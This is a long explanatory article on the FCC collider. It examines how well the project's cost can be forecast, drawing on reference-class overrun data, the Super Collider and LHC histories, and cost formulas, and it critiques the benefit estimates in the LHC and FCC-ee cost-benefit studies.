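# Why the cost-benefit case for giant particle colliders is hard to assess when the returns cannot be forecast

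## The collider decision and the terms used to judge it

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and crosses them inside detectors, which record the particles that come out. Part of the energy of each collision turns into new particles. Most of these decay within a tiny fraction of a second, so physicists reconstruct them from what they decay into. The largest collider is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 km in circumference near Geneva. It belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. In 2012, physicists using the LHC discovered the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other fundamental particles their mass.

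CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring more than three times as long as the Large Hadron Collider. The first stage would cost about 15.3 billion Swiss francs, most of it public money. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard method economists use to assess public projects, compares a project's total costs with its total benefits, and they have applied it to colliders too. The method suits a bridge because planners can estimate how many people will cross it. But a collider's main product is knowledge that nobody has yet, and it is far from obvious how to value that.

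### A precision machine and an energy machine

A collider's energy limits the mass of the particles it can create, because mass and energy convert into each other. More collisions let physicists see rarer processes and measure common ones more exactly. The FCC plan has two machines that would use the same tunnel in turn, one designed to produce many collisions and the other to reach high energy.

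The FCC-ee, which would come first, collides electrons with positrons, their antimatter twins. Neither has any known inner parts, so physicists know how much energy went into each collision, and the debris is fairly clean. The collision energy is limited because electrons on a curved path radiate energy, up to 5% of it on every lap, which the machine has to replace. According to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026), the collision energies would run from 88 to 365 GeV. (One gigaelectronvolt, or GeV, is slightly more than the energy contained in the mass of a proton.) The LHC already reaches almost 14,000 GeV. The FCC-ee would instead produce known particles in large numbers. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) lists the four energies at which it would run, each favouring a different product: the Z boson, pairs of W bosons (the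 W and Z carry the weak nuclear force), the Higgs boson, and pairs of top quarks, the heaviest particles known.

The FCC-hh, which might follow, would collide protons. A proton is some 1,800 times as heavy as an electron and radiates far less, so the same ring can accelerate it to a much higher energy. Physics Today puts the collision energy at 100 TeV (100,000 GeV), about seven times that of the LHC. Protons are made of smaller constituents called partons, and a collision usually involves one parton from each proton, which together carry only a share of the total energy. This is why the official strategy for the field describes a direct reach "well beyond the 10 TeV parton energy scale" rather than a reach of 100 TeV. The FCC-hh would also need bending magnets about twice as strong as the LHC's, which engineers are still developing.

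The FCC-hh could create a heavy new particle directly, if one exists within its range. The FCC-ee would mostly have to infer such a particle from its effects on the Z or the Higgs. A particle too heavy to produce can still shift their behaviour by a fraction of a percent, which becomes detectable with enough collisions. Such a shift would be good evidence of something new but would give little indication of what it is.

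### Where the decision stands

On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents 25 member states, met in Budapest and updated the European Strategy for Particle Physics. The update names the FCC-ee as the preferred next flagship but does not approve its construction. In the *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026), the Council adopted the update as a "scientific vision" that commits no member state to any funding. It asked CERN's management to seek pledges of cash and equipment, and set 2028 as the target for a decision on building. That decision concerns only the FCC-ee, with the FCC-hh treated as a project the tunnel would make possible.

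The timetable depends on the LHC, which shut down in mid-2026 for an upgrade. The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), should run from 2030 to 2041 and deliver more than five times the data. Construction of the FCC-ee would begin in the early 2030s. It would start taking data around 2045 according to Physics Today, while the strategy puts first beams five to seven years after the HL-LHC stops, which means 2046 to 2048. It would then run for fifteen years, until after 2060. Refitting the tunnel for protons would take about ten more years, so the FCC-hh could hardly start before the 2070s, too late for most of the people deciding in 2028 to see its results.

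The project still lacks money. Karl Jakobs, the Freiburg physicist who served as secretary of the strategy process, told Physics Today that it needs several billion francs more than CERN can pay from its own budget, and that member states with rising defence bills may not have the money. Private donors have pledged a combined $1 billion. If the rest cannot be raised, the CERN Council's fallback is a reduced FCC-ee with two experiments instead of four, less power and no top-quark run, which would cut the construction cost by about 15%. Deeper cuts are hard to find because digging the tunnel accounts for slightly more than a third of the cost. All these figures start from an estimate for a machine two decades away, and how far to trust such an estimate is a separate question.

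News since the summer has not settled the decision. In October Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, was lobbying European governments for the money, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times interview, noted that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, had already doubted whether the project is affordable. The European Commission put the FCC among 11 "Moonshot" projects in its draft budget for 2028–2034, as CERN Courier reported. MIT's *Europe is backing the FCC in Daft Punk manner* (2025) found in the detailed documents that the EU's research programme could cover up to 20% of the cost, or about 3 billion of the 15.3 billion francs, which would fill much of the gap. But the budget has to pass first. EU leaders failed to agree on it in late November and postponed it to December, according to International Business Times' *Europe's Budget Summit Just Ended Without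 A Deal* (2026), and Euronews' *Budget de l'UE* (2026) called even a December deal uncertain.

Britain has withdrawn its support for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the LHC's existing experiments, and Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) covered the protest that followed. The withdrawal was not a decision about the FCC, but it gives little reason to think the British government has billions to spare.

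People who live above the tunnel also have a say. France held a public debate from 2 June to 1 October 2026, with a parallel consultation in Switzerland (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026, *Projet FCC du CERN*). More than 2,400 people took part in the meetings, and the French commission in charge scheduled its assessment for 3 December, to which CERN must reply (Terra, 2026, *Haute-Savoie*). The CERN Council will consider the results of both consultations, among other factors, in 2028 (CERN, 2026).

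### Measurements, discoveries and uses

If the Council finds the money for the FCC-ee and the collider works as designed, some of what it would produce is close to certain. According to CERN Courier, it should yield about 6 trillion Z bosons, 240 million pairs of W bosons, 2.7 million Higgs bosons and 2 million pairs of top quarks. Physicists can use these counts to estimate in advance how precise their measurements will be. The chance error in a count of N events is about √N, or 1/√N as a share of the count, which is 0.06% for 2.7 million Higgs bosons. The real errors will be larger, because detectors are imperfect and any one type of decay accounts for only part of the total, but physicists can estimate those effects too. They would get these measurements whether or not they discover anything unexpected. Even if the results agreed with the Standard Model, the present theory of the known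 particles and their forces, they would rule out rival theories that predicted a deviation.

Canelli (2026) points out in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that the Standard Model cannot account for dark matter, the unseen mass whose gravity astronomers detect, or explain why the universe holds so much matter and so little antimatter. Thomson hopes to find "a whole family of Higgs bosons" (headline, Austrian Academy of Sciences [ÖAW], 2026). The FCC might turn up any of this, or none. Before the LHC started, theory gave physicists strong grounds to expect the Higgs boson, or something playing the same role, within the machine's range. They have no such grounds for expecting dark matter at the FCC. The CERN Council's strategy credits the FCC-ee with "outstanding discovery potential", a phrase that does not quantify the chance of a discovery.

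A collider's discoveries may also have practical uses, though these could take decades to appear or never appear at all. The Higgs boson has none fourteen years after its discovery. People who argue for colliders often cite the World Wide Web, which began at CERN in 1989, but it grew out of physicists' need to share information at a large laboratory and did not depend on anything they discovered about particles. Economists call a benefit that reaches people outside a project a spillover. More ordinary spillovers are easier to foresee. CERN expects the FCC-ee to train thousands of young scientists, engineers and technicians and to advance superconducting equipment. Earlier machines produced similar benefits and left records of them, so economists can include these benefits in a benefit-cost ratio for the FCC-ee.

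The word "unforecastable" applies to the discoveries and the later uses. It fits the uses better, because physicists can list possible discoveries and argue about how likely each one is, but nobody can list the uses. The measurements can be forecast in every respect except their worth. A physicist can say fairly closely how precisely the FCC-ee will measure the Higgs boson's properties and still have no idea what that is worth in francs.

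### Expected value and discounting

Cost-benefit analysis has a standard method for handling benefits that are uncertain and far off. Suppose a research project costs 100 million francs today and has a one in ten chance of producing something worth 5 billion francs in 40 years. Otherwise it produces nothing.

The routine starts with the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.1 × 5 billion + 0.9 × 0, or 500 million francs. This is the average an investor would get per project from a great many such projects, although no single outcome is worth 500 million.

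Next comes discounting. A franc in 40 years counts for less than a franc now, partly because today's franc could earn a return in the meantime, and partly because people in the future will probably be richer and need it less. An analyst therefore divides a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which society scales down future amounts. At 3% a year the divisor for 40 years is 3.26, and the 500 million shrinks to 153 million. Subtracting the cost of 100 million leaves a net present value (NPV) of plus 53 million. In general,

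NPV = sum over all years t of (benefits in year t − costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t.

A net present value (NPV) above zero counts in favour of a project. The benefit-cost ratio uses the same figures but divides benefits by costs, here 153/100 or about 1.5, and a ratio above 1 also counts in its favour.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. At a discount rate of 5%, the divisor rises to 7.04, the benefit falls to 71 million francs and the NPV falls to minus 29 million. If the rate is 3% but the chance of the payoff is one in twenty, the NPV is minus 23 million. Both pairs of inputs would look reasonable. At 3%, the project breaks even whenever probability times payoff equals 326 million francs, such as a 6.5% chance of 5 billion or a chance of about one in 15,000 of 5 trillion. An analyst who knows neither the probability nor the payoff can therefore choose values that make the project pass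 or fail.

The FCC's long timeline makes the discounting problem worse. A benefit that arrives in 2100 is worth about 12% of its face value in 2028 at a 3% discount rate, and about 3% at a 5% rate.

### When the probabilities are missing

The one-in-ten chance in the invented project was simply assumed. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished situations by how people can arrive at such probabilities. They can calculate some, as with dice, and estimate others from records. An insurer, for example, cannot say which house will burn, but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Knight called both cases risk. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike others for calculation or records to help, so that people have to use judgement. Knight had business ventures in mind, but a collider that explores energies or precisions nobody has reached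 before seems at least as good an example.

Many decision theorists reject the distinction because they think anyone who must act can always state a probability, for instance by asking what odds they would take in a bet. They may be right, but two physicists with the same evidence could name odds on the FCC finding dark matter that differ by a factor of a hundred, and a finance ministry would have no way to choose between them.

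Later writers have added terms for particular parts of the problem. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model that connects actions to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. The FCC debate arguably involves all three. An unknown unknown is an outcome nobody has thought of, such as an unforeseen use for a particle, so nobody has given it even a rough probability.

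A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that the frequency of their outcomes can guide a forecast. An insurer, for example, uses records of similar houses. The natural reference class for a new collider is earlier colliders, but there have been few of them. Some, like the LHC, searched for a particle that theory had already described, and including those makes the FCC look more promising.

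Building the FCC-ee would cost 15.3 billion francs. Running it for fifteen years would cost more, and the FCC-hh would need a separate budget, bringing the whole programme to tens of billions. That cost is hard to weigh against a return whose size and probability nobody can estimate.

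## How well the cost can be forecast

The 15.3 billion franc cost is itself a forecast. Large projects tend to cost more than their planners expect, and researchers have enough records to estimate by how much, although the records are good for tunnels but poor for colliders.

### Overruns and how to correct for them

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, has spent more than twenty years collecting their estimated and final costs. The newest version of his data covers 11,011 projects of 23 types. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) measured each overrun against the estimate at the time the owner decided to build, and excluded inflation. All 23 types went over budget on average. The average overrun was 1% for solar farms, 15% for roads, 36% for tunnels, 120% for nuclear power stations and 233% for nuclear waste stores. The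 true averages are probably higher, because organisations that keep good records and share them tend to be better managed.

These errors mostly go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, attribute them to optimism and, in some cases, deliberate understatement. They describe the head of a rail company who blamed an overrun on delays, unexpected rock and rising prices. All three are so common that the planners should have allowed for them.

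Reference class forecasting is a way to make that allowance without guessing what will go wrong. It goes back to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Britain and Denmark now require it in transport planning. The planner chooses finished projects that resemble the new one, such as the 69 tunnels in Flyvbjerg's data, and looks at the distribution of their overruns. The tunnels' overruns averaged 36%, and 28% of the tunnels went more than 50% over. The planner then uses these figures to adjust the new estimate. Adding the average overrun raises the estimate for a tunnel priced at 1 billion francs to 1.36 billion. A government that will accept only a 28% risk of overspending would add 50% instead.

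Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure was more flexible. As *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes it, the forecaster moves an expert's estimate towards the class average, and further when experts in that field predict badly.

The difficult step is choosing a class wide enough to show a pattern but narrow enough that its projects resemble the new one. None of Flyvbjerg's 23 types is a particle accelerator. His *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) lists "big science" among the fields with the same problems, but doesn't give a usable percentage for it. Planners of fusion power stations face a similar difficulty, because none has been finished. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), Britain's fusion programme combines nuclear plants, space missions, transport projects and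 large scientific facilities, including CERN, in one class.

### The Super Collider and the LHC

The United States once tried to build a collider almost as large as the FCC, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. It was to have a ring 87 km around and collide protons at 40 TeV, almost three times the energy of the LHC. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) gives its estimated cost as $4.4 billion on approval in 1987 and $11.8 billion in 1993. Between those two estimates, the press was reporting $8.4 billion in March 1993. American consumer prices rose by a little over a quarter over that period, so the estimate more than doubled even after inflation.

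Construction began in 1991. The House of Representatives voted against the project in 1992, but the Senate restored its funding. In October 1993 the House rejected the funding again, the Senate could not restore it, and President Clinton signed the bill that ended the project. By then contractors had bored more than 22 km of tunnel, and the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion.

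The rising price was only one of the reasons Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress also wanted to reduce the deficit, the Cold War had ended, and auditors had criticised the project's management. Some physicists from other fields told Congress that the money would do more good elsewhere. Still, the project would have been much easier to defend if its price had stayed near $4.4 billion.

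The LHC kept much closer to its budget. CERN approved it in the mid-1990s with about 2.6 billion francs for the machine, and a 2001 review found it would need roughly 480 million more, an overrun of 18%. CERN covered the gap partly by borrowing, and the LHC started in 2008 instead of 2005. The LHC reused the tunnel from CERN's previous collider, so the 18% doesn't reflect the risks of digging a new one.

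Some published cost figures for the LHC are much larger. The accelerator physicist Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, lists 6.5 billion francs without overheads or research and development, and *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas* (2013) puts the full cost above $10 billion. Most of the difference between these figures and 2.6 billion comes from counting more items, rather than from cost overruns.

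### Formulas fitted to past accelerators

Two colliders make a very small reference class, and one of them was never finished. Shiltsev tried to get more out of the record with a formula based on 17 accelerators. It estimates the total cost C, in billions of 2014 dollars, from the length of tunnel L in kilometres, the energy E in TeV and the electric power P in megawatts:

C = 2√(L/10) + β√E + 2√(P/100)

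The number β depends on the technology, and is 2 for machines with superconducting magnets. A 100 TeV proton collider with 100 km of tunnel and 400 MW of power would cost about $30 billion (6.3 + 20 + 4). Because of the square roots, a tunnel four times as long costs only twice as much. Costs grow more slowly than size partly because some expenses, such as management and design, hardly increase.

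The formula matches the 17 costs to within about 30%, but ten of the machines, including the Super Collider, had not been built, and three more were still under construction. The formula therefore mostly reproduces other people's estimates, and if those were too low, its results will be too low as well.

A group of American physicists later built a more detailed cost model for Snowmass, the exercise in which they plan the future of their field. The *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force* (2022) describes the model's 30 inputs, such as the length and strength of each kind of magnet. The model also assumes that manufacturers get faster with practice. If the first magnet costs c, the nth costs c/n^b, with b usually between 0.2 and 0.4. At b = 0.3, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of a magnet by about 19%.

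The task force tested the model on six recent accelerators, finished or under construction, and came within 20% of the known costs. This is better evidence than Shiltsev's fit, but it probably overstates the model's accuracy. The test was not fully independent, because the task force based some of the model's settings on experience with the LHC and four of the other accelerators tested. The model also leaves out future price rises and contingency, the reserve for things that go wrong. Rising prices and unexpected problems are two of the main reasons real projects go over budget.

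Estimates for the FCC-ee have grown. Shiltsev quotes a rough price of 5.5 to 7.5 billion francs for TLEP, an early version of the idea with an 80 km tunnel. For Snowmass, the FCC-ee's designers estimated $12 billion. CERN's current estimate is 14 billion francs, excluding what other institutes would pay for the detectors. The designs and the accounting changed between estimates, so this growth is not an overrun in Flyvbjerg's sense. He measures overruns from the decision to build, which for the FCC-ee would come in 2028 at the earliest, so his method would not count any of these earlier increases.

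### What the price includes

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates a cost of 15.3 billion Swiss francs, in 2024 prices, for a collider that can run at the three lowest planned energies, up to the one for producing Higgs bosons. Civil engineering, including the tunnel and surface sites, would cost 6.16 billion. The collider and the booster ring that feeds it would cost 4.14 billion; power, cooling and other infrastructure, 2.84 billion; and the smaller accelerators at the start of the chain, 0.59 billion. CERN would also contribute 0.29 billion to the four experiments, bringing the total to 14.02 billion. Other institutes would pay the remaining 1.3 billion for the experiments.

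The top-quark run costs extra because it needs more cooling and more equipment to accelerate the beams. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025) puts this extra cost at 1.26 billion francs, which would bring the total to about 16.6 billion. The third volume of the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* gives a slightly lower total of 16.2 billion, including four experiments and the top-quark stage. The stated range applies to this second total and runs from 5% below to 20% above it, or 15.4 to 19.4 billion francs.

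*First comments on a descoped/staged FCC-ee* (2026) prices the reduced machine, CERN's fallback, at 12.85 billion francs. Dropping the top-quark run would save 1.26 billion, having two experiments instead of four would save 0.8 billion, and using less power would save 0.35 billion. Subtracting all three from the usual total of 15.3 billion gives roughly 12.85 billion, but that total never included the top-quark run. Subtracting them from 16.6 billion, which does include it, gives about 14.2 billion, over a billion more. The lower price may not be a mistake, because CERN's own 14.02 billion plus the top-quark stage also comes to 15.3 billion. If that was the starting total, the 12.85 billion would leave out other institutes' spending on the detectors.

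None of these prices includes staff. The feasibility study's third volume lists personnel separately at 16.8 billion francs, slightly more than the entire investment, and operation at 4.4 billion. Investment, personnel and operation together come to 37.4 billion. *First comments on a descoped/staged FCC-ee* gives 9.1 billion for fifteen years of operation, about twice the study's figure, perhaps because it includes some staff costs.

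The headline price of an American project would include many more of these expenses, because the US Department of Energy requires a total that covers development, engineering design, management, overheads, contingency and expected price rises. Shiltsev cites studies which found that the American method makes a project look 2 to 2.5 times as expensive as the usual European method does. This is another reason not to conclude from the Super Collider's $11.8 billion and the FCC-ee's 15.3 billion francs that the two machines cost about the same.

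The FCC-hh, the second machine, would be an additional cost. Scientific American reported an estimate of 18.8 billion francs for a proton collider in the existing tunnel. It would reach 85 TeV instead of the 100 TeV first proposed, because CERN assumed it would use magnets of a kind already available. Riordan, in *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, calls its cost "educated guesswork", which seems fair for a machine that would start in the 2070s.

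### Whether 20% is enough

CERN has some grounds for a narrow range. The feasibility study calls its approach "design-to-cost", meaning that engineers adjust the design to fit a price. Outside experts reviewed the 2024 version of the estimate, and it has hardly changed since. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* puts everything except the experiments in cost class 3, on a commonly used scale that runs from class 5 (a first rough figure) to class 1 (close to final). The technology is also fairly mature. The Snowmass task force put the FCC-ee in the lowest of its four tiers of technical risk, and the FCC-hh in the third.

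The range's lopsided shape also makes sense. *The Compact Linear e$^+$e$^-$ Collider (CLIC)* (2025), a study for a rival collider design at CERN, shows one way it could arise. The study separates technical uncertainty, about what the machine will need, from commercial uncertainty, about what suppliers will charge. Its upper margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, while its lower margin is the technical uncertainty alone. If CERN had built the FCC-ee's range this way, −5% and +20% would imply a commercial uncertainty of about 19% and a technical uncertainty of only 5%, which would be remarkably low for a machine of this size.

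The tunnel alone is enough to put the upper limit in doubt. A 20% margin on 16.2 billion francs is 3.2 billion. A 50% overrun in civil engineering would use up 3.1 billion of that, and 28% of the tunnels in Flyvbjerg's data overran by more than 50%. The geology around CERN may be better studied than that of the average tunnel site, but the FCC's tunnel would also be exceptionally long.

Cost forecasts vary widely across other reference classes. The table applies the average overruns from Flyvbjerg and colleagues to the full investment of 16.2 billion francs. The second row leaves out the four project types built mostly from repeated standard units: solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines.

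| Reference class | Projects | Average overrun | More than 50% over | 16.2 billion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% | 22.0 billion |
| All except the four standardised types | 10,399 | 54% | 19% | 24.9 billion |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% | 25.9 billion |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 35.6 billion |

None of these is a close match for a collider, which has no reactor to license, and more than half of the projects in the second row are IT systems. A more favorable calculation would use the tunnel average for civil engineering and the LHC's 18% for everything else. That adds 2.2 billion and 1.8 billion francs, for a total of 20.2 billion, or 25% above the estimate. So even under fairly favorable assumptions, the expected cost is above the top of CERN's range, and a 20% overrun looks closer to normal than to bad.

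CERN expects to pay for most of the FCC-ee from its current annual budget, as it did with the LHC, so a higher cost would probably lead to delays or cuts in the design as well as requests for more money. If CERN stayed within budget by building two experiments instead of four, the collider would deliver less for the same money, and an economist would have to lower the benefits in the net present value calculation.

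A more basic problem with averages is that overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. In the distribution Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to projects that went over budget, the share whose final cost exceeds x times the estimate falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where α is 2.63 for the standardised types and 0.97 for all other projects. At 0.97, each doubling of x roughly halves the number of projects that exceed that multiple. The rarer cases are so much more expensive that they add about as much to the average as the common ones, so the distribution's average is infinite. The average of any real sample is finite but tends to rise as more projects are added.

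The infinite average is not a literal forecast. The estimate of 0.97 is so close to 1, above which the average is finite, that a slightly different mix of projects could raise it above 1. Governments can also stop paying, as the United States did in Texas, although they then lose what they have already spent. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any firm upper limit, including the 35.6 billion in the table.

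Even so, the cost is much easier to forecast than the benefits. Tunnels, earlier accelerators and component prices all give some guide to it. The estimates above range from about 16 to 36 billion francs, a factor of a little over two, and the Super Collider's estimate grew by a factor of 2.7 before Congress cancelled the project. There is no similar guide to the value of the discoveries and their uses, because no record exists of what the discoveries from past colliders were worth.

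## What the cost-benefit studies count and what they leave out

Economists who assess colliders leave out the value of discoveries because there is no record from which to estimate it. They count what a collider produces whether or not it finds anything new, such as trained engineers, more capable suppliers and free software, and compare that with the cost. In the studies of the LHC and the FCC-ee, the benefits exceed the costs by about 20%. CERN (2026) states in a public brochure that the FCC has a positive net present value "even under conservative assumptions". In both studies, though, the surplus is smaller than several of the individual benefits, and the evidence for some of those is thin.

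### How economists valued the LHC

Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, compared the LHC's costs and benefits from 1993, when spending began, to 2025, then the planned end of operation. Their formula is a longer version of the standard one:

NPV = sum over all years t of (SC + TE + HC + CU − K − LS − LO − O) / (1 + r)^t + EXV

The first four terms are benefits. SC is the benefit to scientists, who get data to publish. TE is technological spillovers to suppliers and to people who use CERN's software. HC is human capital, the extra pay that students and young researchers earn later because they trained at the LHC. CU is the cultural benefit to visitors and to people who follow CERN online or in the news. The costs are construction and equipment (K), scientists' pay (LS), other staff's pay (LO) and operation (O). EXV is existence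 value, which Florio and colleagues estimated with a survey and added as a single sum. The discount rate r is 3%, and t is the number of years from 2013, so earlier spending is scaled up and a euro spent in 1995 counts as 1.70 euros.

Florio and colleagues chose a probability distribution for each of 19 uncertain inputs, usually a triangle with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The number of young researchers, for example, could vary by 15% either way. A computer then drew a value for each of the 19, calculated the NPV, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average of the results is the expected NPV, and the share of results below zero is the probability of a loss. Economists call this a Monte Carlo simulation and also use it to assess roads and railways.

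The expected cost was 13.5 billion euros and the expected benefit 16.4 billion, which gives a net present value of 2.9 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2. The probability of a loss was below 9%.

That 9% depends on the 19 distributions and on everything held constant across the 10,000 draws. For example, the simulation varied the number of trainees, but apparently not the main estimate of how much more each would earn. An error in a pricing method would affect every draw, so running more draws would not correct it. The result also depends heavily on the survey used to estimate existence value, which contributes 3.2 billion euros, more than the entire NPV. Without existence value, the benefits come to 13.2 billion, slightly less than the cost, and a loss would be about as likely as a gain.

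### Why unpredictable uses count as zero

Florio and colleagues' full model also includes a term for the unpredictable future uses of new knowledge. They call this term quasi-option value and set it to zero.

Their main reason is that any other number would be a guess. Nobody can say what society would do with supersymmetric particles, which some theories predict, or with the knowledge that the Higgs boson exists. They point out that Einstein's theories of relativity are now used every day in satellite navigation, a century after he published them. This suggests that new knowledge has some chance of being useful, but knowing that would not have helped anyone estimate the value of the theories in advance. Physicists might also have found the Higgs boson later with another machine. In that case, the LHC's contribution was to find it sooner, and nobody knows what that was worth either.

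They also had a more technical reason for leaving out quasi-option value. The term originally meant the value of waiting for information before making an irreversible choice, and some economists think it should not be counted as a benefit at all. In any case, the LHC was already running, so there was no longer a decision to postpone.

Florio and colleagues describe the zero as their main conservative assumption, because they take the true value to be zero or more. That seems reasonable if harmful uses don't outweigh the good ones. But it makes the total conservative only if the estimates of the other benefits are about right, because an omission of unknown size may not offset an overestimate elsewhere.

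### The FCC-ee result

The third volume of the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* applies a similar method to the FCC-ee for the years 2024 to 2064. Economists at CSIL, a Milan consultancy where Sirtori also worked, wrote the background report, *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025), with researchers from Milan and France. CERN, which wants to build the machine, co-wrote the report and so helped to estimate the machine's value.

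At a discount rate of 2.8%, the 16.2 billion francs of investment comes to 10.17 billion, personnel to 7.54 billion and operation to 1.88 billion. Dismantling adds 0.07 billion. The economists also charge the project 0.35 billion for harm to other people. Almost all of this is the cost of carbon emissions, while noise, traffic, radiation and lost farmland and habitat come to about 12 million. The total cost is 20.02 billion francs. The benefits are 23.97 billion, so the net present value is 3.95 billion and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.20.

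The table shows how much of the total cost each benefit covers, with the LHC for comparison. The percentages are rounded.

| Benefit | FCC-ee, billion francs | Share of FCC-ee cost | Share of LHC cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profits of suppliers | 9.57 | 48% | 15% |
| Higher pay of former trainees | 4.99 | 25% | 41% |
| Free software | 4.38 | 22% | 24% |
| Scientific papers | 2.81 | 14% | 2% |
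| Visitors, online audience and media | 2.23 | 11% | 16% |
| Existence value | not counted | – | 24% |
| Total | 23.97 | 120% | 121% |

The two benefit-cost ratios are almost the same, but for different reasons. The FCC-ee economists left existence value out of the net present value, which makes their result stricter in one important respect. Supplier profits and the value of papers now cover much more of the cost, and without that increase the FCC-ee's costs would exceed its benefits.

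The FCC-ee analysis does not yet include a simulation, so it gives no estimate of the probability of a loss, and it uses only one discount rate. A higher rate would probably reduce the surplus without removing it. If each cost and benefit arrived all at once, on the date implied by its discounted and undiscounted values, a rate of 4% would give a net present value of about 1.9 billion francs.

The estimate has fallen. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) describes an earlier version in which benefits exceeded costs by 35%. The economists have since updated the prices, doubled the number of experiments to four, counted environmental harm and dropped some of the less certain benefits.

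The analysis lists but does not count another 6.9 billion francs of possible benefits, mostly from new software for sharing data and running meetings, which CERN would have to decide to develop. But the analysts explain that they stopped once they were confident that benefits at least matched costs. That might be sensible if the aim is only to establish a minimum. However, a positive total is less informative if analysts keep looking for benefits until they reach one.

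### Do suppliers really gain so much?

The largest benefit, 9.57 billion francs, goes to companies that sell to the project. A firm that builds an unusual magnet for CERN may learn something that helps it win other customers. The economists count only the profit from those later sales, because the supplier's profit on the CERN contract is part of the collider's cost.

CERN has studied this effect since the 1970s, at first by asking suppliers. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (Schopper, 2015) describes a 1975 survey in which firms estimated the extra sales and savings they gained from a CERN contract. The average was 3 francs for each franc of the contract, with industry figures ranging from 1.4 in precision mechanics to 4.2 in electronics, optics and computing. Florio and colleagues list another early survey in which the figure was only 1.2.

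For the LHC, Florio and colleagues assumed 3 euros of extra sales over five years for each euro of high-technology orders. With help from CERN staff, they rated a sample of 300 orders on a scale from off-the-shelf goods to products at the frontier of technology, and concluded that about 35% of CERN's purchasing was high-technology. They converted sales into profit using the average gross margin of 1,480 companies in similar industries, which was 13.1%. This gave about 0.39 euros of extra profit for each euro of high-technology orders.

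The FCC-ee economists use much higher figures. They assume 3.06 francs of extra profit for each franc of high-technology orders, almost eight times as much, and 1.96 francs for each franc of low- or moderate-technology orders.

The higher figure is close to one that Giffoni, an economist at CSIL, presented in 2022 as a basis for the FCC-ee estimate. Giffoni's figure draws on a 2018 study by Castelnovo and colleagues, including Florio, Forte and Sirtori, which used company accounts instead of asking the firms. Among the 222 high-technology suppliers with usable accounts, CERN's orders appeared to raise profits by an average of 8.63 million euros per firm. Those firms' contracts were together worth 616 million euros, so the gain was about 3.11 euros of profit per euro of contracts (8.63 × 222 / 616). Low-technology suppliers showed no statistically significant gain.

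Company accounts are better evidence than a firm's opinion of its own success. The difference between high- and low-technology suppliers also fits the theory, since a firm that delivers standard goods has little to learn. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. The average contract was worth about 2.8 million euros, so the firms would have earned three times the value of the contract in extra profit. At a 13.1% margin, that would take about 66 million euros of extra sales per firm. More likely, at least part of the effect arose because companies good enough to win difficult CERN orders were going to grow anyway. Some of the extra profit may also have come at competitors' expense, in which case society gained less than the suppliers did. And if low-technology suppliers gain nothing measurable, 1.96 looks too high for low- or moderate-technology orders.

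This choice determines whether the FCC-ee's NPV is positive or negative. If the figures 3.06 and 1.96 described extra sales, as the LHC study's 3 does, and suppliers kept 13.1% of those sales as profit, the benefit would fall from 9.57 to 1.25 billion francs. The NPV would then fall from 3.95 billion to minus 4.36 billion francs.

### What former trainees earn

Florio and colleagues estimated that training was the largest single benefit of the LHC, at 5.5 billion euros. They counted about 36,800 students and young researchers, so the average trainee gained about 150,000 euros in discounted lifetime pay.

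The evidence was a survey of 384 people from 52 countries. Former trainees estimated how much their time at the LHC had added to their salary, and current ones estimated how much it would add. The averages were very similar, and Florio and colleagues used the figure from those who already had jobs, 9.3%. They added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees had moved from research into better-paid work. They then added the total, 11.8%, to typical American salaries over a 40-year career.

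People can't easily know what they would have earned without some part of their education. The trainees CERN accepts are likely to be able and ambitious, and might have earned more than their peers wherever they trained. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that they would have preferred a comparison group of similar people who never worked at the LHC, but most trainees had arrived too recently for a proper follow-up. They take the close agreement between current and former trainees as a sign that both groups know the job market, though it could equally mean that both had heard the same optimistic stories.

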